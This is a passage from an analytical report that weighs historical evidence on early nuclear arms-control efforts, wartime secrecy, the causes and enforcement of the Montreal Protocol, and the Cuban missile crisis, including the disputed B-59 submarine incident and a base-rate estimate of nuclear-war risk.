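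Zaidi and Dafoe also describe an obstacle that doesn't depend on Stalin's personality. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Soviet fear of this was reasonable, given that in 1947 the political theorist James Burnham publicly called for air strikes on the Soviet Union if subversion failed to destroy the Communist state. How widely the precedent applies depends on whether the main obstacle was Stalin, whose example fits few other leaders, or this dilemma, which could arise between any two rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe also list many differences between AI and nuclear technology that would have to be considered before applying a lesson about inspection to AI.

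### Changing one thing in the past

To call a failure overdetermined is to make a counterfactual claim, that removing one cause would have left the outcome the same. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out criteria for judging such claims in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Three of them are especially useful here:

- The researcher should state exactly what changes, and change as little as possible.
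- The change should be compatible with everything else she leaves in place.
- She should be able to trace each step from the change to the new outcome, using well-supported ideas about how people and states behave.

Suppose Truman had sent Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee behind the original report, to the UN instead of Baruch. This change is small and requires nothing else about the world of 1946 to be different. Acheson would presumably have presented a plan closer to his committee's. Stalin would still have faced foreign control of Soviet uranium while the Americans kept their bombs until the end, and he would probably have refused. This counterfactual meets the criteria and supports Zaidi and Dafoe.

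They list several changes that might have produced an agreement, including military parity between the superpowers and leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. They call these distant counterfactuals, and most of them are, because each would require a very different 1940s. But one example, taken from Zubok, is that Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945 and his successors might have been more accommodating. He was 66, so his death is a small change to imagine. If it could have led to an agreement, then Stalin mattered more than the word "overdetermined" suggests. The consequences are hard to trace, though, because his successors would have inherited the same bomb project and the same reasons to fear inspectors.

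Bohr's proposal is a more promising place to look for a small change with large effects, since he made it before either side had a bomb. But two of the main studies disagree about whether he persuaded Roosevelt. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to persuade Churchill, and that Churchill blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Bohr only thought he had made an impression, and that Roosevelt mainly came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk. Changing Churchill's mind might have been enough to open talks with Stalin if Ord is right, but Roosevelt would also have had to change his mind if Zaidi and Dafoe are. Neither study shows that Stalin would have agreed to anything in such talks.

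*Are you really in a race?*, an essay based mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, contains a bolder counterfactual. If scientists had not pushed for an American bomb, it might have arrived perhaps a decade later, after Stalin's death in March 1953, when the prospects for international control might have been much better.

This counterfactual does not meet the second criterion. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the radical proposals of 1946 partly to the experience of a terrible war, the rebuilding of international institutions and the shock of the bomb's sudden appearance. Delaying the bomb until the mid-1950s removes Stalin, but also much of what made Washington willing to discuss giving up its monopoly.

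The initial change is also hard to specify. The scientists' best-known intervention, the letter that Einstein and the physicist Leó Szilárd sent to Roosevelt in August 1939, led to very little spending. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of its programme as in the previous three. He gives much of the credit for the expansion to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who flew from Britain in 1941 to find out why the Americans had ignored a British report on the bomb. Deleting the letter alone might therefore change little, but deleting the British research as well is a much bigger change.

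### Why three studies disagree about secrecy

Secrecy continued throughout the period, from physicists withholding results in 1939 to generals withholding how many bombs existed in 1946. Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe studied overlapping parts of this history.

*New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced its release of Grace's study, says people had cited Szilárd as someone who predicted nuclear weapons years in advance and successfully reduced the danger. Grace set out to check whether this was true. Szilárd had patented the nuclear chain reaction by 1934 and, according to AI Impacts, got the British authorities to keep the patent secret by 1936. Grace asked the historian Alex Wellerstein how this could have helped, since a patent usually makes an invention more public (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted in 2014). She concluded that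 Szilárd's success with secrecy was limited or ambiguous at best.

Ord gives Szilárd more credit on some points, though he agrees that the patent had hardly any strategic effect. Szilárd could not stop a French team from publishing on the chain reaction in 1939. But he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor, and in 1940 he persuaded another physicist, Louis Turner, to hold back an article describing the route to a plutonium bomb. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they rejected it and relied on heavy water, which came from a single plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord thinks they probably had to rely on heavy water because Fermi had not published his finding.

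There is good evidence that Szilárd persuaded Fermi to stay silent, but it is doubtful that this silence made a difference. It mattered only if the Germans would have noticed Fermi's paper and acted on it. Ord himself points out that Soviet scientists published accurate graphite measurements in a prominent journal, and that the Germans apparently never noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had just won a Nobel Prize, would have been harder to miss, so the question remains open. Still, Grace's word "ambiguous" fairly describes even Szilárd's best-known success.

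Ord bases his advice for the future more on the later years, when secrecy failed against a determined opponent. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages from the American and British programmes, which is often estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord concludes that key ideas from an AI project would probably leak within two months to two years, even with security as tight as at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. A leading developer therefore could not count on having time for safety work at the end.

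He also thinks secrecy made the bomb project less safe. In 1942 its physicists calculated that an atomic explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere, and no outsider checked their work. In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb test by a factor of three.

Zaidi and Dafoe are the most critical of secrecy, because they examine its effects within the American government. A war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, although the United States had about seven at the end of that year. Groves could win arguments by saying that his opponents lacked the relevant information, and he was badly wrong about Soviet progress. Zaidi and Dafoe advise governments to expand secrecy only after careful thought and to seek a wide range of views. They also acknowledge that secret talks can sometimes help rivals cooperate, as when Nixon approached China.

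These writers disagree mostly because they studied different secrets. Grace looks at physicists who tried to keep ideas from Nazi Germany, and Ord also follows those ideas to the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe look at officials who kept facts from colleagues, Congress and the public. Withholding the graphite result could have slowed Germany, even though hiding the size of the arsenal misled American planners. The evidence therefore doesn't support a single lesson that secrecy works or that it backfires.

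Another dispute is whether to judge people by what they knew or by what happened. *Are you really in a race?* advises caution when people emphasise secrecy, but it mainly argues that the scientists were racing nobody, because Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Ord accepts that Germany never came close to a bomb, but thinks the race was a reasonable precaution given what people knew at the time. He is also surprised that the Americans and British spied so little on the German programme until late in the war. Evidence about what Allied intelligence could have discovered in 1942 might resolve this dispute, whereas more evidence about Szilárd would not.

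## Why states agreed to protect the ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in fridges, spray cans and foam, destroy it. In 1987 governments agreed to cut them under the Montreal Protocol, and every state has since joined. People who want a treaty on a new danger cite this success more than any other.

The ozone case is hard to learn from because nearly everything that might help a treaty was present at once. At least five explanations have serious defenders, though the order of events rules out some versions of them.

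### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their hypothesis that CFCs break down in the stratosphere and destroy ozone |
| 1977 | The US Congress tells regulators to act on ozone despite scientific uncertainty; a meeting called by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) agrees a World Plan of Action |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most aerosol sprays |
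| 1980 | DuPont, the largest CFC producer, patents a process for making a substitute, HFC-134a |
| January 1982 | A UNEP working group starts drafting a convention |
| 22 March 1985 | States adopt the Vienna Convention, which commits them to cooperate but not to cut anything |
| 16 May 1985 | Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey report the ozone hole |
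| September 1986 | DuPont comes out in favour of international limits on CFCs |
| 16 September 1987 | 24 states and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries will halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s |
| 30 September 1987 | Scientists who flew instruments into the hole announce first results pointing to chlorine as the cause |
| 15 March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reports ozone losses well outside Antarctica |
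| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | In London, the parties agree to end CFC use by 2000 and create a fund for developing countries |

Popular accounts often get the order of events wrong. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) opens by describing the world's response to a problem "discovered in 1985", though it later traces the talks back to 1977. An essay on warnings and treaties in The Option Space, a newsletter, lists the fund for developing countries among the solutions already available when scientists found the hole, but the parties created the fund five years later.

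### The shock of the ozone hole

According to The Option Space, the ozone hole made a treaty urgent, but it led to one only because institutions, substitutes and political support were already in place. This is a more careful explanation than the simplest one, which is that the hole frightened governments into agreeing.

Negotiations began three years before the ozone hole was reported, so its discovery did not start them. States adopted the Vienna Convention eight weeks before the paper by Farman and his colleagues reported the hole. The plan for a second treaty with actual cuts also predates the paper. According to the Stimson Center, officials from six countries proposed a resolution calling for such a treaty to accompany the convention.

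The ozone hole may still have turned a stuck negotiation into a successful one, but this is unproven. Governments couldn't agree on any cuts in Vienna, and thirty months later they agreed to halve CFC use. If the hole made the difference, it should have come up in the talks. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that it did not, because nobody could yet explain it and the delegates were working from models of the whole atmosphere. The first good evidence that chlorine was to blame came two weeks after the signing. However, Benedick has a stake in this account, which makes the diplomats look far-sighted, and the hole may have worried delegates even if they kept it off the agenda.

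The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, goes further and challenges the whole of the usual account, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, politicians responded, and industry then invented substitutes. He cites an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of the respondents expressed serious concern about it. The United States signed the Montreal Protocol a few months before the poll and ratified it a few months after.

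The poll is good evidence against a groundswell of public alarm. It is weaker evidence that opinion didn't matter, because slightly less than half the country could still be a lot of worried voters, and one poll can't show whether concern had risen since 1985. Pielke also notes that leading newspapers in four countries ran very few ozone stories between 1977 and 1985. That fits his view of the Vienna Convention, which governments negotiated with little public attention, but the count ends just as the ozone hole became news. By contrast, the Stimson Center credits the public, the media and campaigners with a prominent role. Most of its evidence for the public's role concerns attention, such as the appeal of the phrase "ozone hole", and it names no decision that changed as a result.

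### Scientists whom officials trusted

Peter Haas, also a political scientist, gave experts much of the credit in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He described an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy goals. Members worked in or advised bodies such as UNEP and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and Haas argued that governments moved furthest where the network had most influence.

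Governments negotiated while the science was still unsettled. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Some members of Congress used the 1982 report to argue against regulating CFCs, as Pielke notes, but the talks continued. Haas's argument is compatible with this uncertainty, because it is about which people officials listened to and doesn't require those people to have been certain.

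Governments with the same science took different positions, which counts against Haas's claim that a network of experts shaped their policies. By 1986 every delegation could read the same international assessment, yet the United States wanted to cut CFCs by about 95% in stages, while the European Community, under pressure from Britain and France, wanted little more than a freeze. Haas answers that the network was weaker in London and Paris. That may be true, but Britain and France also had CFC exporters to protect, and his answer explains little unless someone measures the network's influence separately from the policies it supposedly produced.

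### DuPont's commercial interest

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported regulation as a business strategy. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins. International limits would push customers towards more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was better placed to make than its competitors.

Pielke reports that DuPont had a quarter of the world CFC market in the late 1970s and identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976. Pielke also reports that the company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the signing, and that in 1988 the head of its CFC division talked of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market".

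That remark dates from after the signing, when the company had good reason to be optimistic, so it is weak evidence of DuPont's motives in 1986. Having a patent also does not mean having a product. DuPont largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it around 1986.

New scientific evidence appears to have persuaded DuPont to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, turned down three senators who had asked the company to stop, saying that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel then published its report, and twenty days after Heckert's refusal DuPont announced that it would stop. This sequence is also strong evidence against the idea that DuPont wanted a ban all along, because it should then have welcomed the senators' request.

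DuPont had less to fear from limits on CFCs than its rivals did, and it preferred a treaty to American rules that would bind only American firms. When it stopped opposing limits in 1986, it made it easier for the Reagan administration to ask for them. Pielke quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the problem a chicken-and-egg situation because substitutes would not appear without regulation, but regulation was impossible without the promise of substitutes. The dates fit her description better than they fit the claim that substitutes were ready before regulation.

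### What the United States stood to gain

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the United States acted because the protocol was a very good deal for it. He relies on EPA estimates of the costs and benefits to Americans, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |
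| The United States makes the same cuts alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | $1,342 billion |

Most of the benefits are skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the totals depend heavily on how the EPA valued lives in the distant future. But even if the protocol's benefits were 99% smaller, they would be about $36 billion, which is more than the costs. The table also shows why the United States would want a treaty even though acting alone would pay, since other countries' cuts were worth another $2,212 billion to Americans at no extra cost.

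On these figures, the United States should have been willing to cut CFCs even if no other country did. It did so in 1978, but only for aerosols. Pielke explains that Congress dealt first with "nonessential" uses, for which substitutes were readily available, and put off the harder ones. For nearly a decade afterwards, the US government did little about CFCs in fridges and foam. This counts against the theory, unless officials did not yet know how favourable the figures were.

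That is plausible, because American officials settled their negotiating position in November 1986, before the EPA had finished the analysis that Sunstein cites. Economic estimates did matter the following spring, when some members of the administration tried to weaken the position. Benedick reports that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which found benefits far above costs, helped defeat them. So the costs and benefits better explain why the United States kept its position than why it adopted it.

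Britain and France signed partly because the protocol required much less than the Americans wanted. The final cut of 50% was a compromise between the American and European positions. West Germany's support for stronger controls had also left Britain and France with fewer allies.

### Trade rules, money and regular reviews

Developing countries had less to gain and produced few CFCs at the time, so the United States' reasons for joining don't explain theirs. Three writers emphasize the treaty's design instead. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), stresses its trade rules. Parties may not trade CFCs with states outside the treaty, so an outsider loses suppliers and customers every time another state joins. Once enough states have joined, an outsider loses more by staying out than by joining. Benedick also stresses the trade rules, along with deadlines flexible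 enough for countries with different needs. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), focuses more on how expert reviews allowed the parties to tighten the controls.

Trade rules alone didn't persuade China and India to join soon after 1987. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries agreed in London to pay the extra costs of compliance through the Multilateral Fund and to share the best substitutes. According to the Stimson Center, the money attracted China, while India had worried about depending on rich countries for technology. The fund's committee has seven donor and seven recipient countries, and its decisions need a majority of each group, so neither group can run the fund alone.

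This timing suggests that the fund mattered, but it doesn't show that the trade rules failed. The ban on importing CFCs from states outside the treaty began in 1990, and the ban on exporting to them was due in 1993, so both incentives to join grew in the same years. Records of how China and India decided would help separate their effects, as would studying states that joined although they could expect almost nothing from the fund.

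Parson's explanation applies to the tightening of the controls. The protocol requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, advised by expert panels. The technical panel included engineers from industry, who knew which substitutes worked before anyone had published the results. The timing fits Parson's account, since the panels first reported in 1989, a year before the parties tightened the controls in London. The parties later brought the deadline for rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996.

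The Montreal Protocol's reviews, fund and trade rules were not yet operating when states signed it in September 1987, so they can explain the signing only through what delegates expected of them. The best-supported causes of the signing are American pressure, backed by favourable economics and a network of experts in government, and the end of a major producer's resistance. The best-supported causes of the later tightening are the findings of 1987 and 1988 and the treaty's reviews. The fund and trade rules best explain how membership became universal. The ozone hole probably influenced the tightening more than the signing, after scientists had shown what caused it.

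### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Governments report their own production under the Montreal Protocol, which makes cheating tempting. When states miss their targets, a committee of ten parties responds gently, naming them and helping them catch up.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, even though the ban had covered every country since 2010 and reported production was close to zero. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, found that factories there were illegally making and using the chemical, and the Chinese government took action against them. Global emissions had dropped sharply by 2019.

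The reporting system did not detect the increase in CFC-11 emissions at all. Air sampling did, but only after several years, and largely because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world. Researchers could trace only part of the increase with confidence, because many regions have no sampling station close enough.

The parties now have a similar problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the family of substitutes that includes HFC-134a. They extended the protocol to HFCs in 2016 because they warm the climate, though they spare the ozone layer. Measured emissions of one HFC, HFC-23, are higher than countries report. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties encouraged governments to share observations voluntarily, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which services the treaty. They discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the global South, but could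 not agree on how host countries would run them. Meanwhile, the existing network is shrinking, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

WMO and UNEP publish a scientific assessment every four years. The last full assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

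The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence of whether the treaty worked. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to weather, because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica trapped cold air in 2026. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the air is a better guide to what the treaty achieved. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if those chemicals were still at their 2000 peak (The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)). The hole measured 10.5 million square miles at its largest, so it would have been about 10% to 20% larger.

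The long-run effect is probably much bigger. In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The simulation overstates the treaty's own effect because it removes all regulation, not just the Montreal Protocol. On the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them.

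Recovery could also be slower than the 2022 assessment expected. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape and that use would decline. An April 2026 study, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the chemicals escape. At current rates, this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by around seven years.

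Funding has also fallen. In Kigali the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, compared with $965 million for the previous three years. Almost half of the new total was carried over from earlier years. The Environmental Investigation Agency had estimated that developing countries would need at least $1.23 billion (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)).

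### Which lessons hold up

The history shows that governments can start to limit a danger while scientists still disagree about its size. The clearest example is aerosols, where limits cost very little. The history also shows that a weak agreement can become a strong one. The Vienna Convention required no cuts, but five years later the parties had agreed to eliminate CFCs. We can't infer from one case how often that happens, and many framework agreements may have stayed weak.

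The CFC-11 episode supports the view that parties to a treaty should not rely on governments' own reports when results can be measured independently. The case for combining trade penalties with payments is reasonable but less certain, because nobody knows how the treaty would have fared with only one of them.

States were already negotiating before the dramatic warning came, so the ozone case gives little support to the popular lesson that such warnings bring states to the negotiating table. Judging whether warnings help in general would require comparing ozone with other cases. The history also gives no reason to wait for public demand or for finished substitutes. But it doesn't show that substitutes are unimportant, since DuPont would probably have fought much harder without the prospect of any.

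Even the better lessons come from an unusually small industry. The Stimson Center cites a count of 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances in the early days. In 1988 Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, counted 38 companies making CFCs and said you could get them all into one room.

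## The Cuban missile crisis and the evidence of near misses

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known near miss, meaning an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. Nobody can measure how close the world came to a nuclear war that did not happen, whereas scientists can sample the air to find out what the ozone treaty did. Historians have drawn several incompatible lessons from the crisis, partly because important sources stayed secret for decades.

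### The thirteen days

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He and a group of advisers, called ExComm, debated whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or blockade it. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to do so if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On 27 October he publicly asked for the removal of American missiles in Turkey as well. That day Soviet troops in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot, another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and American ships pursued a Soviet submarine until it surfaced. On 28 October Khrushchev announced by radio that he would withdraw the missiles. Ordinary messages between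 the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and in 1963 their governments set up a hotline.

### How new sources changed the lesson

The earliest lesson drawn from the crisis was that toughness works. The Cold War International History Project, which publishes documents from once-secret archives, describes the old story as one of unprovoked Soviet aggression and tough American brinkmanship. Memoirs by Kennedy's aides Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, published in 1965, and by his brother Robert, whose *Thirteen Days* appeared posthumously in 1969, weakened the idea that toughness alone had worked. They described a president who resisted calls for an air strike and gave Khrushchev time to retreat. Schlesinger called Kennedy's handling of the crisis "so brilliantly controlled, so matchlessly calibrated".

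Political scientist Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) weakened the lesson that leaders can finely calibrate a crisis. It explained the same events with three models. The rational actor model treats a government as one person choosing the best means to an end. The organisational process model treats it as a set of organisations following their routines, and the governmental politics model treats it as a group of officials who want different things and bargain. Soviet troops built the missile sites in their standard layout and barely camouflaged them, so American analysts recognised them from the air. The organisational process model explains this better than the rational actor model, because the Soviet government wanted secrecy but its units built the sites as they did at home.

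Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the ExComm meetings, and the historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published transcripts in 1997. The tapes weakened the psychologist Irving Janis's 1972 claim that ExComm was a model of careful group deliberation. They also cast doubt on theוportrayal of Robert Kennedy in *Thirteen Days* as a steady opponent of attacking Cuba, since on the first day he wonders whether the United States could find a pretext for an invasion. On 27 October most of the advisers oppose trading the missiles in Turkey, and the president keeps returning to the idea. The good outcome may therefore have owed more to the president's caution than to the group's procedure. But he knew about the microphones and most of the others did not, so the tapes are better evidence of his advisers' views than of his own.

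The exchange over Turkey undermines the lesson that Kennedy won without conceding anything. On the evening of 27 October, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the American missiles would leave Turkey within months, as long as Moscow kept this secret. *Thirteen Days* mentions the conversation but denies that there was a deal. At a conference in Moscow in 1989, Sorensen, who edited the book, admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had been explicit about the deal and that he had cut this out. For twenty years, then, people who cited the crisis as proof that firmness works without concessions were relying on an account that had been edited to hide the deal.

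The Moscow meeting was one of several conferences between 1987 and 2002 that brought together American, Soviet and eventually Cuban veterans of the crisis. The conferences weakened the idea that the Soviet deployment was unprovoked. Soviet and Cuban participants said they had expected an American invasion after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and a campaign of sabotage. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, denied that the United States had intended to invade, but conceded that in their place he would have expected an invasion too.

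At a conference in Havana in January 1992, the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov disclosed that there had also been short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba for use against an invasion force. Later documents indicate that there were about a hundred warheads. The disclosure undermined the belief, common among Kennedy's military advisers, that the United States' much stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean would have made the risk of an invasion bearable. Gribkov also said that the local commander had authority to fire some of these weapons. This was at best an exaggeration, since Moscow had drafted such an order but not signed it, and on 27 October it explicitly forbade the commander to use nuclear weapons without permission. It is not known whether he would have obeyed during an invasion.

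Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found in Soviet archives that Khrushchev had told his colleagues by 25 October that he was prepared to exchange the missiles for a promise not to invade Cuba (*One Hell of a Gamble*, 1997). This weakens the claim that the ultimatums of the final weekend forced him to retreat. They also report that he had already decided to accept Kennedy's terms when Dobrynin's report about Turkey reached the meeting on 28 October, so Kennedy's secret concession may not have been necessary.

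The Cold War International History Project has published Khrushchev's explanation of why he sent the missiles and then withdrew them, which he gave to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October 1962, two days after the crisis. In that respect it is a much better source than a memoir. But he was explaining a retreat to an ally, so he had every reason to describe it as a success.

In May 2022 the Russian defence ministry declassified a further set of files. *Blundering on the brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023) uses them to cast doubt on another lesson, that the Soviet side had planned its moves carefully. The Wilson Center, which hosts a collection of these files, also notes that the operation was not meticulously planned. In the spring of 1962 the commander of the Soviet missile forces visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and came back confident that palm trees would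 hide the missiles. Seven weeks later, according to Radchenko and Zubok, the general in charge of the missile division flew over the island and saw too few palm trees to hide them. Allison had attributed the poor camouflage to routine. The newer evidence adds a planning mistake as a second explanation, and both can be true.

Recent histories tend to describe the crisis as a near-catastrophe with a lucky outcome, according to Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*. One of them, Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, relies on Ukrainian records, which were easier to access than those in Moscow and include the unit histories and memoirs of officers who served in Cuba. Like almost any army's records, these are full of confusion and accidents, so a historian who reads them will probably find more luck than one who reads cabinet minutes.

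Writers still disagree about how dangerous the crisis was. The American Scholar contrasts Plokhy with Theodore Voorhees, a lawyer whose history of the crisis argues that there was never much risk of nuclear war. Voorhees can point to good evidence that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted one. But whether that would have been enough to prevent a war depends on how well they controlled people they could not talk to, such as the captain of a submarine.

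### Who said what about submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. On 24 October Kennedy and his advisers discussed how the Navy would signal Soviet submarines to surface by dropping practice depth charges, which are small explosives. On 27 October American ships dropped these charges to signal one of the four, B-59, whose captain was Valentin Savitsky. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was also on board.

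The evidence about what followed is less clear-cut than the popular story that Arkhipov saved the world. In Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), three officers vote on whether to fire the torpedo, and Arkhipov votes against it. In Nautilus, the other two senior officers want to fire at an American aircraft carrier and Arkhipov vetoes it. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, has collected most of the documents. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) is the first full account in print and includes the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept team.

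| Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Logs of American ships | They track a submarine, drop practice depth charges and see it surface on the evening of 27 October |
| December 1962 | Draft report by the Soviet submarine commanders | Nothing about any incident on B-59 |
| 1995 | Newspaper article by Mozgovoi, based on interviews with Orlov | First public claim that the captain nearly used the nuclear torpedo |
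| October 1997 | Conference talk by Arkhipov | American planes and ships shocked the captain, who could have dived and treated it as war; nothing about Arkhipov's own role |
| 2002 | Mozgovoi's book and a conference in Havana | Orlov describes the captain's order to prepare the torpedo |
| July 2012 | Interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines | The captain gives the order after surfacing, and Arkhipov calms him |

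Orlov's account describes no vote at the decisive moment. Savitsky shouts that the crew will die but will sink all the enemy ships, then controls his anger, consults Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decides to surface. The story of a vote may be an inference from the rules. Peace News writes that Savitsky needed the consent of both other senior officers to fire, which would have given Arkhipov a veto, but Orlov doesn't describe him using one.

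The accounts also disagree about when the danger arose. According to Peace News, Orlov and two other officers from B-59 agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied while the submarine was still submerged, then changed his mind. In Ketov's version, B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries. Savitsky climbed onto the conning tower, where searchlights blinded him and aircraft fired past the boat, and he concluded that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

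Savitsky may have lost his temper twice, or someone may have misremembered when or where a single outburst happened. Neither Orlov nor Ketov could settle this from what he saw, because Orlov was not on the conning tower and Ketov was not on B-59. Savitsky had died by the time of the 1997 conference, so Arkhipov is the only eyewitness on the tower to have spoken in public, and he avoided the subject.

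Arkhipov's talk is still the most useful of these sources, because he disliked the story but confirmed part of it. He called Mozgovoi's article part of a plot to defame Soviet military leaders. If nothing had happened, he could have said so. Instead he gave details of the American behaviour, including more than 300 shells fired from automatic cannons, and described how a captain might instinctively have dived and considered himself at war. But he was replying to Mozgovoi, so his talk is not fully independent of Orlov's account.

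The 1962 draft report does not mention the incident, but this doesn't help to decide whether it happened, since the report would also leave out an incident that never occurred. The National Security Archive takes the omission as a sign that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret. They may well have, because it would have been embarrassing to tell Moscow that a captain had nearly started a nuclear war.

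The sources strongly support the claims that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, that the Americans harassed it without knowing this, and that Savitsky at some point thought he might be under attack. He probably called for the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. It is unclear whether Savitsky meant to fire or only to have the weapon ready. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites 2007 work by the Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya, according to which the submarine was never close to launching. Ketov gave Savranskaya his version five years later. Even a launch would not have made nuclear war certain, because Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. Russia's still-secret files on the submarine operation might settle some of these questions.

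The story that one brave officer prevented a nuclear war is therefore a poor basis for a lesson. A less dramatic lesson, which holds in every version of events, is that neither Kennedy nor the destroyer captains knew what weapons the Soviet submarines carried, even though Kennedy took an unusual interest in how his navy would signal to them.

### What 81 years without a nuclear war can show

Since August 1945 there have been 81 years without a nuclear attack. Suppose that each year carries the same risk *p* of nuclear war and that the years are independent, so that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through 81 years without a war is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 81 times. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

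(1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 0.036

A yearly risk of 3.6% or less is compatible with the record at 95% confidence, meaning that a higher risk would have produced such a peaceful record less than one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% probability that the risk is below 3.6%, which would also depend on what one believed beforehand.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next ten years |
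|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1% |
| 1% | 44% | 10% |
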